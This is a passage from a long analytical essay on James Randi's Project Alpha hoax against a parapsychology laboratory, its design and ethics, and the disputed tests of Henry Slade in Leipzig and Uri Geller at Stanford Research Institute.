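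The magicians also tampered with other apparatus. One experiment used small objects balanced under a clear dome, which should have kept out draughts. While the researchers had the dome off to change the object, one of the magicians slipped a tiny ball of foil into the groove where the dome rested. This left a gap under the rim that he could blow through. Sealing the rim and checking around it before each trial would have stopped him. Edwards made a digital clock malfunction by putting it in a microwave oven for a few seconds, which he could do only because nobody was watching it.

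### Learning from the cameras

The laboratory filmed many sessions, which is usually a good safeguard because a researcher can watch a recording again without being hurried or distracted. But it also let the subjects see themselves on the monitors and watch the tapes afterwards. The subjects would fail on purpose the first time, study the tape to learn what the camera could see, and change the trick before trying again.

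Edwards also noticed that one camera operator was alert to sleight of hand, so he asked for that man as his assistant in an experiment, and a less attentive operator took over the camera. When the magicians had no way to cheat under a new procedure, they could complain of "bad vibrations" and postpone the test. Randi had warned against such requests.

After the hoax, Martin Gardner, a mathematics writer and critic of psychic claims, recommended using hidden cameras to test people who claim psychic powers. Phillips objects in Storm and Phillips that secretly filming the subjects would have got him into trouble with the university's ethics committee. That may be true, but he could have kept his visible cameras and stopped showing the subjects the tapes.

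### The open window

During one visit, Shaw and Edwards climbed into the laboratory at night through an open window and disturbed things inside. In the morning, the staff found what looked like the effects of psychokinesis. According to Krippner's review, Phillips suspected the truth and told a colleague that "a couple of young rascals" had come in through the window and tricked him.

Phillips had worked out the method with no training in magic, but he set this suspicion aside and did not share it with his staff because he could not see why the two would play tricks. Krippner finds the decision puzzling and writes that he would have sent them away. Phillips also had letters from a magician urging him to guard against cheats, so he might have guessed that someone wanted to test him.

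A lock on the window would have kept the magicians out. Even more simply, the researchers could have disregarded anything that happened while nobody was watching.

Phillips also mentions an unnamed physicist "of good common standing" who "saw what was going on right away". Krippner notes that Phillips never explains why nobody took the man more seriously. The physicist was not a parapsychologist, and nothing in the story suggests that he knew magic. The anecdote has little detail, but if Phillips remembers it correctly, a physicist's training did not prevent him from seeing through the tricks. Phillips told the *Post* that he trusted the young men completely, which may have put him at a disadvantage.

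### A rumour and a convention

Phillips and his colleague Mark Shafer described the early work in a short report, "Exploratory research with two new psychic metal-benders", for the Parapsychological Association's convention in Syracuse, New York, in August 1981. By then the secret was starting to leak.

Truzzi learned of the hoax in late July from a magician in whom Randi had confided, and wrote to Randi that he had deep misgivings. Randi telephoned and denied that the project existed, until Truzzi said that a mutual friend had confirmed it. Accounts differ on what Truzzi did next. In Zetetic Scholar he insists that he told none of Randi's victims and confided only in a few key people, especially science journalists, who as far as he knew kept the secret. Phillips believes that Truzzi told two leading parapsychologists, Charles Honorton and Robert Morris, and left it to them whether to warn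 the laboratory. Honorton warned the laboratory but didn't say where he had heard about the hoax, so Phillips had to treat the warning as hearsay. According to Krippner, Morris also passed on the warning.

Phillips and Truzzi could both be telling the truth about the main point, since Honorton was not one of the victims and Truzzi never names everyone he told. But if Truzzi did tell Honorton, he was wrong to think that everyone he told had kept quiet. Phillips's account is good evidence of the warning he received, but weaker evidence of its source.

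Phillips asked Randi for a tape of metal-bending done by trickery and showed it at the convention before his own tape of Shaw and Edwards. He told the audience that the laboratory was not claiming to have recorded genuine psychokinesis, and asked for advice on how to do better. Truzzi, who was there, describes the reaction as clearly hostile. People asked how the two tapes differed. Honorton said that such work was setting parapsychology back many years. Some people there found the laboratory's film so bad that they suspected Phillips and Randi of working together to see whether the parapsychologists would fall for it.

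Randi sat next to Truzzi during the session. According to Truzzi, Randi admitted that most of the audience had not been fooled and said he was proud of them. The audience members believed in psychic powers or at least took them seriously, and many were scientists. But they had some advantages over Phillips. They had just watched a magician's version of the same effects, and they could judge the tape without having met the two likeable young men in it.

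### When did Phillips ask for help?

Truzzi stresses that Phillips went to Randi for advice before the convention. Storm and Phillips also date the change to the summer of 1981. But in a July 1983 letter to Krippner, Randi wrote that Phillips had ignored his suggestions until Syracuse, became alarmed at the reaction to the two tapes, and tightened the controls only because Randi insisted. He added that Phillips had then recalled the written report to insert words such as "apparently" and "ostensible". Phillips agrees that he added such words after talking to Randi, and says he had also heard the rumour by then.

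Most of this is consistent if Phillips asked for the tape before the convention and began following the rest of the advice afterward. He admitted to the *Post* that he should have taken Randi's help earlier.

Randi's story became simpler as he retold it. *No, James Randi Didn't Destroy Skepticism by Being Skeptical* (2020), from the sceptical website Skepchick, reports that decades later he described researchers who were completely fooled, refused his offers of help and published several papers about the boys. The article notes that the researchers did eventually ask for his help and never published a peer-reviewed paper, though they gave one credulous talk. Phillips would dispute "credulous", since he had asked his audience for criticism. The 1981 report did appear in the convention's proceedings.

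On 1 September 1981 the laboratory issued a public statement on each of the two men. It reported "several events of interest" but said it did not claim to have conclusive evidence of psychic ability.

### The effects disappear

After Syracuse, the researchers told Shaw and Edwards that the exploratory stage was over and that future experiments would have adequate controls. Michael Thalbourne, an Australian parapsychologist with a doctorate from Edinburgh, joined the laboratory late in 1981 as its principal researcher and directed the new work. The staff presented two reports at the Association's convention in August 1982, one on an ESP experiment with drawings and one on PK, and found no significant psychic effect in either. According to Truzzi, the two magicians said they had used no trickery in these experiments.

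Once the laboratory introduced ordinary controls, the two men could no longer do anything remarkable, despite two years of practice at fooling its researchers. This is strong evidence that the controls were enough, but it doesn't show which precaution mattered most, because the researchers changed many things at once. The magicians also knew that the staff had become suspicious, so they may have taken fewer risks.

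In December 1981 Randi told the staff about a 1980 *Skeptical Inquirer* article in which two authors described testing Shaw and finding no psychic ability. The staff did not immediately accept that conclusion. Phillips replied in January that the article had little force. He argued that it proved only that Shaw had failed under the testers' controls, and that nobody had caught him cheating.

Phillips was right that a failed test does not prove fraud, but the article was a very good guide to what to expect from Shaw. His powers had vanished under controls once before, and they soon did so again.

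In February 1982 Krippner and William Braud, another parapsychologist, visited the laboratory at the same time. Braud watched through a one-way window as one of the young men tossed what seemed to be an invisible thread over an imaginary object, then moved both about with his fingers. Magicians use fine thread to move things without apparent contact, so he was probably practising, or perhaps having fun. Krippner interviewed both men and noticed that their stories were inflated. One said that parapsychology laboratories "all over the country" had tested them, when they had made brief visits to an organisation in Wisconsin and a psychiatrist in Florida.

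The two visitors concluded that they were looking at a hoax. When the magicians made rude remarks about "The Amusing Randi", Braud and Krippner raised the possibility that Randi had planted them. The young men joked and changed the subject. Krippner regrets not asking them directly, because Randi's rule would have required them to confess.

They might not have obeyed. Randi said nobody ever asked, but a university spokesman said someone had confronted the pair and they had not confessed. Shaw and Edwards remembered only that people had told them about a rumour. Truzzi thought Randi was silly to emphasise this, because an experimenter has no reason to expect a cheat to confess when asked, and the controls should catch him either way.

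Braud and Krippner took their suspicions to the staff. One staff member replied that the business with the thread was habitual "playacting" that they had all seen before, treating a clue as unimportant because it was familiar. Another said that some past psychics had cheated but also had real powers. That reasoning would excuse almost any clue, since someone who accepts it can catch a claimant cheating and still believe in him. Wallace had defended Davey's slate-writing in much the same way.

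On 1 April 1982, during the hoax, Randi gave Phillips a "Straight Spoon Award" for deciding to redesign his experiments. The laboratory stopped testing the two men that July. Thalbourne later explained that the staff had concluded the men were far less psychic than they had led everyone to expect, not that they were frauds. Phillips may have kept an open mind for longer. Truzzi's bibliography lists a November 1982 article in the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* with a headline that gives Phillips's view as being that psychic power had bent a key. The headline does not identify the key's owner, and its wording is the newspaper's rather than Phillips's.

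### Berthold Schwarz

Shaw had his greatest success outside St. Louis. Berthold Schwarz, the psychiatrist in Florida, tested him at his own expense and became thoroughly convinced. Schwarz wrote a monograph on Shaw's supposed telekinesis, "Taming the Poltergeist", as a supplement to a journal of psychosomatic dentistry and medicine. He withdrew it after it was printed but before its official publication.

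Truzzi calls Schwarz the project's chief victim and describes him as an unusually warm and trusting man who was not an experimenter. He adds that Schwarz's fellow parapsychologists never endorsed his claims about Shaw. Even after the hoax was revealed, Schwarz kept arguing that a few of the events might have been genuine, because Randi had not explained how Shaw did every one of them. Randi had good reason to protect methods that other magicians use, but his silence left room for this argument, just as Davey's silence had for Wallace's.

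Schwarz had a gravely ill daughter whom orthodox medicine could not help, and he had hoped that Shaw's powers might. He also accused Shaw of encouraging them both in this hope. Shaw denied it when Truzzi asked him in 1983, and Randi refused to answer what he regarded as an insult. Schwarz said there was a tape of Shaw speaking at an institute for rehabilitation engineering about the healing potential of telekinesis. Truzzi, who reports all this, does not claim to have heard the tape. He adds that Randi may not have known everything Shaw said when the two were apart.

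### The press conference

Randi revealed the hoax on 28 January 1983 at a press conference arranged by the science magazine *Discover*. He introduced Shaw and Edwards as psychics, and when someone asked how they did it, Edwards replied that they cheated. Phillips had less than two days' notice and no invitation. Randi described the project as a serious sociological experiment that was not meant to embarrass anyone, and didn't mention that he had given Phillips an award the year before.

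Phillips told the *Post* that lying to researchers raised ethical issues, but that he felt "exhilarated" because his laboratory had eventually reached the right conclusion and had never made a conclusive claim in print. He planned to check the backgrounds of future subjects and to accept none from out of town. Hosting and testing the two magicians had reportedly cost the laboratory $10,000, but it decided not to sue. Phillips and Randi agreed that the hoax had been worthwhile, though they and their supporters have argued ever since about what it proved. That summer the Parapsychological Association resolved that researchers testing PK on visible objects should work with a magician.

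Mark Shafer, one of the deceived researchers, who co-wrote the 1981 report, may have been more enthusiastic than Phillips. The *New York Times* quoted Krippner as calling the project a "magnificent experiment" in a letter to Randi. Krippner had written no such letter, but he received angry mail from colleagues who believed he had. He still has a letter in which Randi apologizes and attributes the remark to Shafer. Some thirty years later, Phillips wrote that its true origin might never be known.

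The laboratory seems to have stayed open until 1985, more than two years after the press conference and slightly longer than McDonnell's gift was meant to last. People often say that the hoax closed it, and Krippner gives August 1983 as the date in this popular story. Phillips disagrees, writing that McDonnell's death in 1980 "ensured that the laboratory in St. Louis would not continue" beyond its original five years. Krippner accepts this, but allows that the hoax may have spoiled an attempt to get an extension.

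## What Project Alpha did and did not prove

When Randi revealed the hoax, he asked people to treat it as a "legitimate, serious sociological experiment". Many of his admirers seem to have enjoyed it as a prank without worrying much about its design. Truzzi took this request seriously and, in his Zetetic Scholar essay, examined Project Alpha as he would any other experiment, asking what Randi set out to test and what result would have counted against him.

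### The challenge Randi was answering

Randi usually attacked psychics by performing the same feats himself. Parapsychologists routinely replied that the existence of wigs does not show that nobody has real hair. Randi accepted this logic, writing in 1980 that his duplications did not prove that psychics cheat, only that suspecting trickery was more rational than believing in their powers. Truzzi notes that Randi often sounded much surer when speaking less formally.

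Randi's opponents therefore dared him to do his tricks in a laboratory, under the conditions the psychic had faced. For example, Randi said on television that he could reproduce the feats of Ted Serios, who seemed to put images on film by thought, but according to Psi Encyclopedia, Randi backed out when people pressed him to prove it. The conditions would have included a strip search and a sealed, lead-lined chamber.

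The dare was less fair than it sounds, because nobody had a complete record of the original conditions and researchers will watch a known magician more closely than a promising psychic. Randi needed to get in under a false identity. In 1975 he visited the offices of *Psychic News*, an English spiritualist newspaper, under his family name, Zwinge, and convinced the staff that he was a major new psychic.

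Spiritualist journalists are not laboratory scientists, and in 1979 the sociologist Trevor Pinch added the objection that anyone who wants to show that fraud explains a published result must first get a faked result published as a paranormal claim, because otherwise a critic can say that the fake was never convincing. Pinch compared such a fake to a rabbit pulled out of a hat that the magician never showed to be empty. He wrote that nobody had yet reported a faked result that met his condition, or at least none that deserved scientific attention, and indicated in a footnote that he meant the *Psychic News* visit.

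Truzzi does not think Randi was replying to Pinch directly, but Project Alpha was an attempt to solve the same problem. It came close, because Phillips and Shafer reported apparent psychokinesis to their colleagues, and their report went into the convention's proceedings. But Phillips introduced his tape with a disclaimer, and most of the parapsychologists who saw it distrusted it, so a critic could still say that the paranormal interpretation had never convinced the field. Schwarz made a much bolder claim, but only in the monograph he withdrew.

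Truzzi had hoped for a more valuable result, because Randi told him that Shaw and Edwards might go on to be tested by researchers who had already vouched for other young metal-benders. John Hasted, the physicist who used strain gauges, was a prime target. If Hasted had vouched for two known fakes, they would have served as a control group for his earlier subjects, and his readers would have had a strong reason to doubt those subjects too.

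Hasted reportedly grew cautious as rumours spread. In August 1982 *The Times* of London printed a rumour that Randi was planning a coup to show up parapsychologists as "a gullible body of fools". The Skeptical Inquirer describes a small panic among the delegates at a conference where Randi was due to present a paper, which turned out to be constructive advice on testing metal-benders. Truzzi suspects that Randi ended the project when he did partly to meet the deadline for a television special, with only "a couple of minnows" to show for it.

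### Success without a definition

Randi knew how to set a clear test. In March 1979, eight months before Shaw and Edwards reached St. Louis, he tested whether four dowsers could find water flowing through buried pipes in a field near Rome. The dowsers used pegs to mark where they thought the pipes were. Any dowser who placed two-thirds of his pegs within eight inches of a pipe would win $10,000, but none of them did.

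Truzzi asks whether the person behind any planted deception stated in advance what the possible results would mean. Randi apparently had not done so for Project Alpha. Nobody knew how many researchers he had to fool or how thoroughly, and nobody had said whether the loosely controlled sessions or the strict ones were the real test. Thalbourne could therefore argue that the project failed, because the laboratory's formal experiments were proof against fraud, while Randi counted it as a triumph.

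Randi also controlled whether anyone would hear about it if the project failed. If Phillips had sent the two magicians home after the first dinner, the public would probably never have learned that he had not been fooled. Randi said he hoped the researchers would be vigilant enough to make the project fail, but Truzzi did not believe him.

The same fault is easier to see in Project Beta. At the 1983 press conference, Randi announced that it was already under way and would fail if the people he had caught adopted strict standards. Many researchers assumed that he had planted more magicians. Truzzi heard that some postponed their work. He also heard that a British university returned most of a gift of about $5,000 because a researcher there feared it was part of the plot.

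In August Randi declared Beta a great success. He explained that he had been waiting to see whether parapsychologists would ask magicians for help, and now they had. Krippner, in his review of Storm and Phillips, remembers hearing the announcement at Randi's house. Another guest, the Edinburgh parapsychologist John Beloff, had just been discussing a young man who claimed to bend metal inside a sealed cube, and Beloff wanted Randi's advice.

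In January, good controls were expected to make Beta fail, but in August Randi counted the researchers' new caution as its success. Truzzi thinks the original Beta was another trap that went wrong. He believes Randi renamed it Project Gamma, which Randi had just announced as unfinished, and gave the name Beta to something that had already turned out well. Randi's early letters hinted that particular researchers were caught up in Beta. As evidence that Beta was harmless, he cited a letter he had written in April, three months after the announcement. Truzzi calls his theory likely but not proved. If he is right, Randi was using multiple end points, a dodge his own prize contracts were designed to prevent.

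Randi's claim to have changed the field's behaviour is also open to question. Truzzi had spent nearly two years urging the Parapsychological Association to approach magicians' organisations, independently of Alpha, and Krippner, who introduced the 1983 resolution, had long recommended consulting magicians. The hoax may have helped the resolution pass, but it was not the only reason for it.

Truzzi also complains that Randi never fully disclosed his methods. He grants that a magician may keep secrets, and he believes Shaw and Edwards cheated throughout. But he says anyone who agrees is partly relying on the hoaxers' word, which their deception gives people reason to doubt. When David Jones showed a fake perpetual-motion machine to enthusiasts and told them it was a hoax, one accused him of lying to protect his secret.

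This objection is a weak defence of psychic powers. Ordinary tricks account for the bent keys, the fuses and the sealed envelopes, and it would be strange if two admitted cheats had used real psychokinesis for the rest. The secrecy matters more to someone designing an experiment, because they cannot learn how to block a trick that nobody has explained.

### Was the early work only exploratory?

Martin Gardner called the hoax a landmark in the history of psychokinesis research. Phillips, in Storm and Phillips, describes Gardner's view that an experimenter should suspect from the beginning that anyone who claims psychic ability intends to deceive. On that view, the informality of the early sessions is no excuse. Some leading parapsychologists shared the concern about standards. Robert Morris told the *Washington Post*, in the story reprinted with the CIA paper, that many experiments in the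 field had been "entirely too lax".

Phillips and Thalbourne reply that the early work was exploratory and that critics should judge the laboratory by its formal experiments. Louis Lasagna sided with the laboratory in a 1984 magazine article, writing that he would rather make an occasional mistake than "miss a real live miracle". Phillips also complains that Gardner wrote at length about the laboratory's errors but said little about the sound experiments that followed. He says he has a letter in which Randi denies any obligation to mention those experiments. Randi did cover the later period in the second of two articles for the *Skeptical Inquirer*, but a sceptical anthology reprinted only the first.

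The later experiments deserve more credit than they usually get. The early ones are harder to defend because the laboratory reported them to other researchers and then changed the wording of its report. Truzzi's bibliography lists a version handed out at the 1981 convention and a revised one in the proceedings. Randi and Phillips agree that Phillips added qualifiers such as "apparently" after they talked.

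The passages quoted in the *Post* already contain some of these words, in the phrases "apparently powerful subjects" and "apparent psychokinetic metal-bending on numerous occasions". The newspaper may have quoted the revised text, or the first version may already have been partly hedged. If Phillips did add "apparently" and "apparent" later, the original said that two powerful subjects had bent metal by psychokinesis many times. That would have been very close to the paranormal claim that Pinch demanded, even in a paper with "exploratory" in its title.

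The title also called Shaw and Edwards "psychic metal-benders", and the phrase remained in the proceedings. A year later, after the strict experiments, the laboratory called them "ostensible psychokinetes" and "special subjects" in its papers.

Calling the work exploratory also does not excuse the false statement that Edwards never touched the keys. A researcher doing exploratory work may reasonably leave out a control, but should not claim to have used one.

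The laboratory's caution also came partly from Randi. In another version of his notes to Storm and Phillips, Phillips writes that the laboratory changed its approach because of the letter in which Randi called the two men frauds. Phillips describes this kind of self-correction as the heart of science. The laboratory did correct itself, but with a lot of help from Randi, who was running the hoax.

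Because Randi sent warnings, neither he nor Phillips can show whether Phillips would have found the problem alone. Randi would have had to stop the warnings and keep the secret to find out, which would have given his critics a better case that he had simply set the laboratory up to fail.

### Training, hope and a small sample

Critics often blame scientists' arrogance for cases like this one. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books argues that some scientists think anyone trained in observation and experiment should be able to tell a psychic from a conjuror, while most other people expect a magician to fool them. The Skeptic's Dictionary similarly says that eminent scientists in the history of parapsychology assumed intelligence, experimental skill and diligence would guarantee a fair test.

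Arrogance could explain Phillips's first reply to Randi, since he was confident that he could manage without a magician. But it doesn't explain very well why he later asked for Randi's help and showed his doubtful tape to a room full of critics.

Hope may explain more. Phillips had been interested in parapsychology for about ten years, and Schwarz wanted help for his daughter. Walter Uphoff, an independent researcher also impressed by the pair, kept suggesting that some of their effects were genuine even after they had confessed. The committee of Washington University scientists that voted to refuse McDonnell's money had nothing to do with the tests, so many of the scientists most likely to be suspicious had in effect removed themselves from Randi's sample before he began.

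Other people with scientific training did better than Phillips, but under different conditions. Braud and Krippner suspected a hoax within one visit, but they came after the laboratory had tightened its controls. Much of the convention audience was unimpressed, but they had just seen Randi's tape. Nobody showed the same tricks under the same conditions to scientists and non-scientists, or to hopeful and doubtful observers. We therefore cannot determine from Project Alpha how much Phillips's training helped or hurt him, or how much of his mistake came from liking the two young men.

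Project Alpha showed that an experimental physicist with good equipment and written advice from a magician can watch simple tricks for many months and think the performers are probably psychic. Retellings have exaggerated the story, though. The Skeptic's Dictionary says the two performers fooled the scientists for four years, but the loosely controlled testing lasted less than two.

Alpha also gives a fairly good answer to the question about money that first interested Randi. Scratching a number on a spoon costs nothing, and a larger budget would not have supplied the controls that Phillips lacked. Randi's results do not show whether other laboratories had the same problem.

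### A false grant for Randi

Dennis Stillings, who ran a small Minneapolis group called the Archaeus Project, was angry that Randi seemed to be blaming people for believing lies. He set out to show that anyone could fall for a lie, including Randi. He printed a fake one-page issue of his group's newsletter and mailed only two copies, to Shaw and Edwards, expecting them to pass it on. It announced that the group had received $217,000 for psychokinesis research and education, and invited metal-bending researchers and gifted subjects to apply. Stillings also wrote to Shaw, telling him not to apply because he was a fraud.

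Randi gave annual mock prizes, the Uri Awards, to people he thought had been foolish about psychic claims. On 1 April 1983 he gave one to the Medtronics Corporation for granting Stillings $250,000 to observe people who bend spoons at parties. He also said that Stillings had then offered money to one of the Project Alpha magicians. But the fake newsletter had not named a donor, the sum was wrong, and Stillings had told Shaw not to apply.

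Randi apologised to Medtronics and admitted the mistake privately, including in a letter that Stillings obtained from him by posing as someone else. By the time Truzzi wrote, Randi had not acknowledged the error in public, and the *Skeptical Inquirer* had printed his list of awards, leaving that one out without saying so.

Truzzi thought the original prank was a bit silly, because Randi never claimed that nobody could fool him and magicians fool each other all the time. The details Randi had added troubled him more. These errors made a ridiculous grant sound more ridiculous, much as the errors of Davey's sitters had made his slate-writing sound more impossible. Randi's experience with sleight of hand did not help him question a printed notice that confirmed what he already thought of metal-bending research, though a phone call to Medtronics would have been enough to check it.

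Randi was also less skilled at designing tests for other people to use. In 1982 he published a kit for testing ESP. The parapsychologist K. Ramakrishna Rao reviewed it and found that Randi did not seem to understand double-blinding, in which neither the subject nor the person running the trial knows the answer, and that the symbols were visible through the backs of the cards. Rao had no reason to favor Randi, but his claim about the cards is easy to check. Truzzi thought scientists should treat Randi as an excellent expert witness on trickery, and he blamed them more than Randi for letting him act as the judge of a whole field.

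### Lying to researchers

Gardner called Alpha entrapment. Truzzi preferred "sabotage", because the researchers had done nothing dishonest and the only proven fraud was the one Randi had brought in. He did not think sabotage was always wrong. Companies pay people to try to breach their security, and he suggested that parapsychologists had some duty to test their own controls similarly.

Phillips had not agreed to be deceived, unlike a company that hires a burglar to test its security. A laboratory could consent in general terms by accepting that a fake subject might turn up over the next few years. The staff would still not know whom to suspect, and they might be more careful than usual, which would be welcome.

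A psychologist who did what Randi did might have been expelled from the American Psychological Association, but Randi belonged to no organisation with rules against it. Krippner gives this as one reason he turned down a colleague who thought the hoax had broken federal law and wanted him to take legal action. He also knew that the Parapsychological Association could not afford it.

Randi did not intend anyone to lose money, but the laboratory reportedly spent $10,000 hosting and testing his two magicians, and Schwarz paid his own costs. Schwarz's charge that Shaw encouraged his hopes for his sick daughter is much more serious. Shaw flatly denied it, and the dispute remains unresolved. Even if Shaw was telling the truth, Randi's rule about confessing when asked did little to protect Schwarz, who trusted Shaw and had no reason to ask. Anyone who sends false psychics to strangers should expect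 some of those strangers to want a cure and plan to stop the deception when that happens.

Truzzi knew about the hoax for a year and a half and decided not to warn its victims, partly because he thought it might produce important results. He writes that, as far as he could find out, nothing he did hurt anyone. But Schwarz's monograph dates from 1982, and a warning in 1981 might have spared him the embarrassment. Truzzi does not say whether he knew at the time that Schwarz was involved.

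Defenders of the hoax can point out that Phillips, its main target, agreed in 1983 that it had been worthwhile. His view supports their case, but he could not forgive Randi on behalf of Schwarz or Thalbourne. Thalbourne arrived after the loose experiments, was never deceived, and felt at the end of his life that the affair had unfairly damaged his reputation. Phillips was less forgiving in his later notes, where he writes that people who deceive honest researchers and expose them to public ridicule have "some explaining to do", and that Gardner had only listed the laboratory's mistakes.

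Much of the damage came from the publicity. In an editorial, *Discover*, which had arranged the press conference, called parapsychologists' reports "naive, if not deceitful" and suggested that the American Association for the Advancement of Science consider expelling the Parapsychological Association. Randi had sat among the association's members in Syracuse and seen that they were unimpressed by the tape. He told Truzzi that the editorial went further than he would, but he never wrote to the magazine to say so.

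## Disputed cases: Henry Slade in Leipzig and Uri Geller at Stanford Research Institute

Shaw and Edwards eventually explained how they had fooled Phillips. Henry Slade never gave the physicist Johann Zöllner such an explanation, and Uri Geller never gave one to the physicists Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff. All three scientists had good reputations, and they reported results that they thought no trick could have produced. Critics have proposed many tricks, of which witnesses saw a few. Others have shown that some of the rest would work, but several are only guesses.

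### Slade in London and Leipzig

Slade was the American medium whose slate-writing Davey later imitated. In September 1876 the zoologist E. Ray Lankester visited him in London, snatched the slate before the spirits were supposed to have started, and found writing already on it. Lankester prosecuted him, and a magistrate at Bow Street sentenced Slade to three months in prison with hard labour for using "subtle crafts and devices" to deceive. Slade won his appeal on a technicality because the conviction left out some words of the statute. He had left the country by the time Lankester tried to prosecute him again.

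Lankester could not say on which side of a slate one message had appeared, and he suggested that Slade might have turned the slate over while taking it out from under the table. Charles Massey, a barrister who believed in the phenomena, discusses this suggestion in his preface to the English edition of Zöllner's *Transcendental Physics*. He thought it had some force, so he made Slade draw a slate out inch by inch as soon as the scratching stopped. The writing was on the upper surface, which had been against the table. This showed that Slade had not turned the slate over while removing it, but he could still have written the message earlier, as Lankester believed he had caught him doing.

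Zöllner, a professor of physics and astronomy at Leipzig, began testing Slade in December 1877. He already had a theory that a medium might confirm. If the two ends of a cord are sealed together, nobody can tie an ordinary knot in it, because one strand would have to pass through another. In four-dimensional space, the strand could move a little way in the extra direction, pass the other strand, and come back on the far side. In much the same way, a person can step over a line on the floor that a creature confined to the floor could never cross. Zöllner reasoned that four-dimensional beings could knot a sealed cord and might be responsible for what happened at séances. He wrote about this in August 1877, before he had attended a séance.

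According to an 1878 report reproduced in Teopedia's *A New Manifestation with Dr. Slade at Leipzig University*, Zöllner held the sealed ends of a string on 17 December while the rest of it lay on his knees, and four knots appeared in it within a few minutes. In a passage quoted elsewhere on Teopedia, Zöllner writes that the string is in front of him with its seal intact and that he can produce it as proof.

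The experiment was cleverly chosen because it left an object that others could examine, so they did not have to rely on anyone's memory of the evening. The seal stopped Slade from tying knots in Zöllner's string, but he could still have swapped that string for one he had knotted and then sealed, if he could copy the seal or get hold of a string that Zöllner had sealed earlier. Nobody saw him do this, so the swap is conjecture, but it is a much simpler explanation than a fourth dimension.

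Massey argued that if Slade had consciously produced such effects, he must have discovered remarkable secrets of nature and would have used them to make a fortune. This argument holds only if the string on Zöllner's knees was the same one throughout.

Slade may have known what Zöllner was hoping for, which makes the successful prediction much weaker support for Zöllner's theory than it would normally be. A reviewer in The Spectator noted in *Modern Spiritualism* (1880) that Zöllner had held the theory first and then found it confirmed, "as seems often to happen in similar instances".

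Zöllner also tried an experiment that would have been much harder to fake. He supplied two solid rings, turned from different woods, and hoped that the spirits would link them. Linked rings with no join in either would have been very good evidence, because Slade could not simply have made a pair at home. Instead, the rings turned up around the leg of a small table. Zöllner was delighted, although he had not asked for this result. Someone who could take the table apart unobserved could have put the rings there, but this explanation is also conjecture.

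### The witnesses and the Seybert Commission

Three of Zöllner's eminent colleagues attended some of the sittings: Wilhelm Weber, 73, one of the most respected physicists in Germany; Gustav Fechner, 76, who had founded the experimental study of sensation; and the mathematician Wilhelm Scheibner. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Zöllner, Johann C. F. (1834-1882)* describes Zöllner as a somewhat naive investigator who could not detect the frauds of several mediums.

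Slade faced a more suspicious audience in Philadelphia. Henry Seybert, a spiritualist, had left money to the University of Pennsylvania on condition that it investigate spiritualism, and the university appointed a commission that published a preliminary report in 1887. The members concluded that Slade prepared his long messages before the sitting and scrawled the short ones under the table. At their last sitting with him, they noticed two slates leaning against a table leg within his reach. One member managed to knock them over with his foot, and the commission saw writing on them.

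Witnesses in two countries saw signs that the writing in Slade's performances had been prepared. He very likely cheated in Leipzig too, but their evidence does not explain how the knots got into the string.

George Fullerton, a philosopher and the commission's secretary, went to Germany in 1886 to question the surviving witnesses. He reported that Fechner had been partly blind at the time and had relied largely on Zöllner's observations, that Scheibner also had poor sight and was not fully convinced, and that Weber still vouched for what he had seen. He also reported that Zöllner, who had died in 1882, had been mentally unsound. This is the weakest part of his report, because it rests on the opinions of colleagues who had been embarrassed by Zöllner's beliefs. Fullerton's most useful finding was that none of the four had any experience of conjuring.

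The commission had caught Slade, but a better performer using the same kind of trick fooled some of its members. Harry Kellar, the stage magician whom Eglinton had once baffled, performed slate-writing for them, and they had no idea how he did it until he explained the method to one of them.

### Geller's drawings and the die

Targ and Puthoff were laser physicists at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California. Geller first worked with them for about six weeks in late 1972, when they tried to film him bending metal without touching it. They write in their 1977 book *Mind-Reach* that he never did this under controlled conditions, though almost everybody at lunch ended up with a bent spoon. They decided to concentrate on telepathy, which Geller liked to demonstrate in the mornings as a warm-up.

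The drawing tests reported in *Nature* on 18 October 1974 took place over seven days in August 1973. In a typical trial the experimenters shut Geller in a double-walled steel room and only then chose a target. At first they opened a dictionary at random and drew the first item that could be drawn. In later trials they took the target from a pool of pictures or had other SRI staff provide it. Geller drew what he thought the target was, or declined to answer, and the experimenters took his paper before showing him the picture. For the last three trials he sat in a copper-screened cage 54 metres from a computer that held the target.

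Geller submitted drawings in ten of the 13 trials. Two SRI scientists who were not otherwise involved in the research each tried to match the ten targets to his ten sets of drawings, and both got all ten right. Random matching would do this about once in 3.6 million attempts (10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1).

Some of Geller's drawings were strikingly similar to the targets. When the target was a bunch of grapes, he drew 24 grapes, the same number as in the original. He did worse with a devil that the experimenters had drawn in an office 475 metres away. He drew the tablets of the Ten Commandments and a worm coming out of an apple, and complained that he could not work out the target. The judges still matched his response to the devil correctly, but they could use each target only once, so good likenesses for the other nine targets would have been enough to determine the tenth match.

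In another test, an experimenter shook a steel box with a die inside and put it on a table, and Geller wrote down which face was on top. He declined to answer on two of the ten throws and was right on the other eight. Someone guessing would get all eight right about once in 1.7 million attempts.

The experimenters sealed a hundred pictures in double envelopes lined with black cardboard, and nobody present knew what was in any particular envelope. Over three days, Geller's drawings matched the pictures no better than chance. He also declined to answer when a scientist locked a drawing in the steel room and left the area before Geller arrived. Targ and Puthoff thought that he might need someone nearby who knew the target. A person who relied on overhearing the answer, or on a friend who could find it out, would need that too. The die test fits neither explanation, because nobody knew the answer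 until the box was open.

The right to decline a trial also helps a cheat, who can sit out every trial in which his method has not worked. It does not distort the statistics if the subject is guessing, because he has to decide before he learns the answer. The odds of one in several million show that Geller was not just guessing, but they do not show how he knew the answers.

### An apologetic editorial

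*Nature* printed the paper with an unusual editorial. TIME reports that the editors called the work "weak in design and presentation", found its details "disconcertingly vague" and thought the experimenters had shown a lack of skill. They published it because two qualified scientists at a major institute had submitted it, because the subject deserved investigation, and because other researchers could then judge the work for themselves. They added that publication was not a seal of approval.

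The referees were particularly unhappy that the paper said so little about precautions against fraud. Some also doubted that opening a dictionary was a random enough way to choose targets. Targ and Puthoff dismiss this objection as spurious, and they are probably right that the method made little difference. A poor selection method might help a lucky guesser, but it could hardly explain the 24 grapes. The vagueness about fraud was a much more serious fault, because trickery was the main alternative to their conclusion.

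### What counts as controlled

Ray Hyman, a psychologist and magician, visited SRI on 8 December 1972 with George Lawrence, who managed research projects for the US Department of Defense, and the psychologist Robert Van de Castle. Targ and Puthoff would not let them watch an experiment, but invited them to try their own tests on Geller. In *Mind-Reach*, they single out a test by Van de Castle as done "under good control". In that test, Geller reproduced a drawing that Van de Castle had made and sealed in double envelopes, out of Geller's sight.

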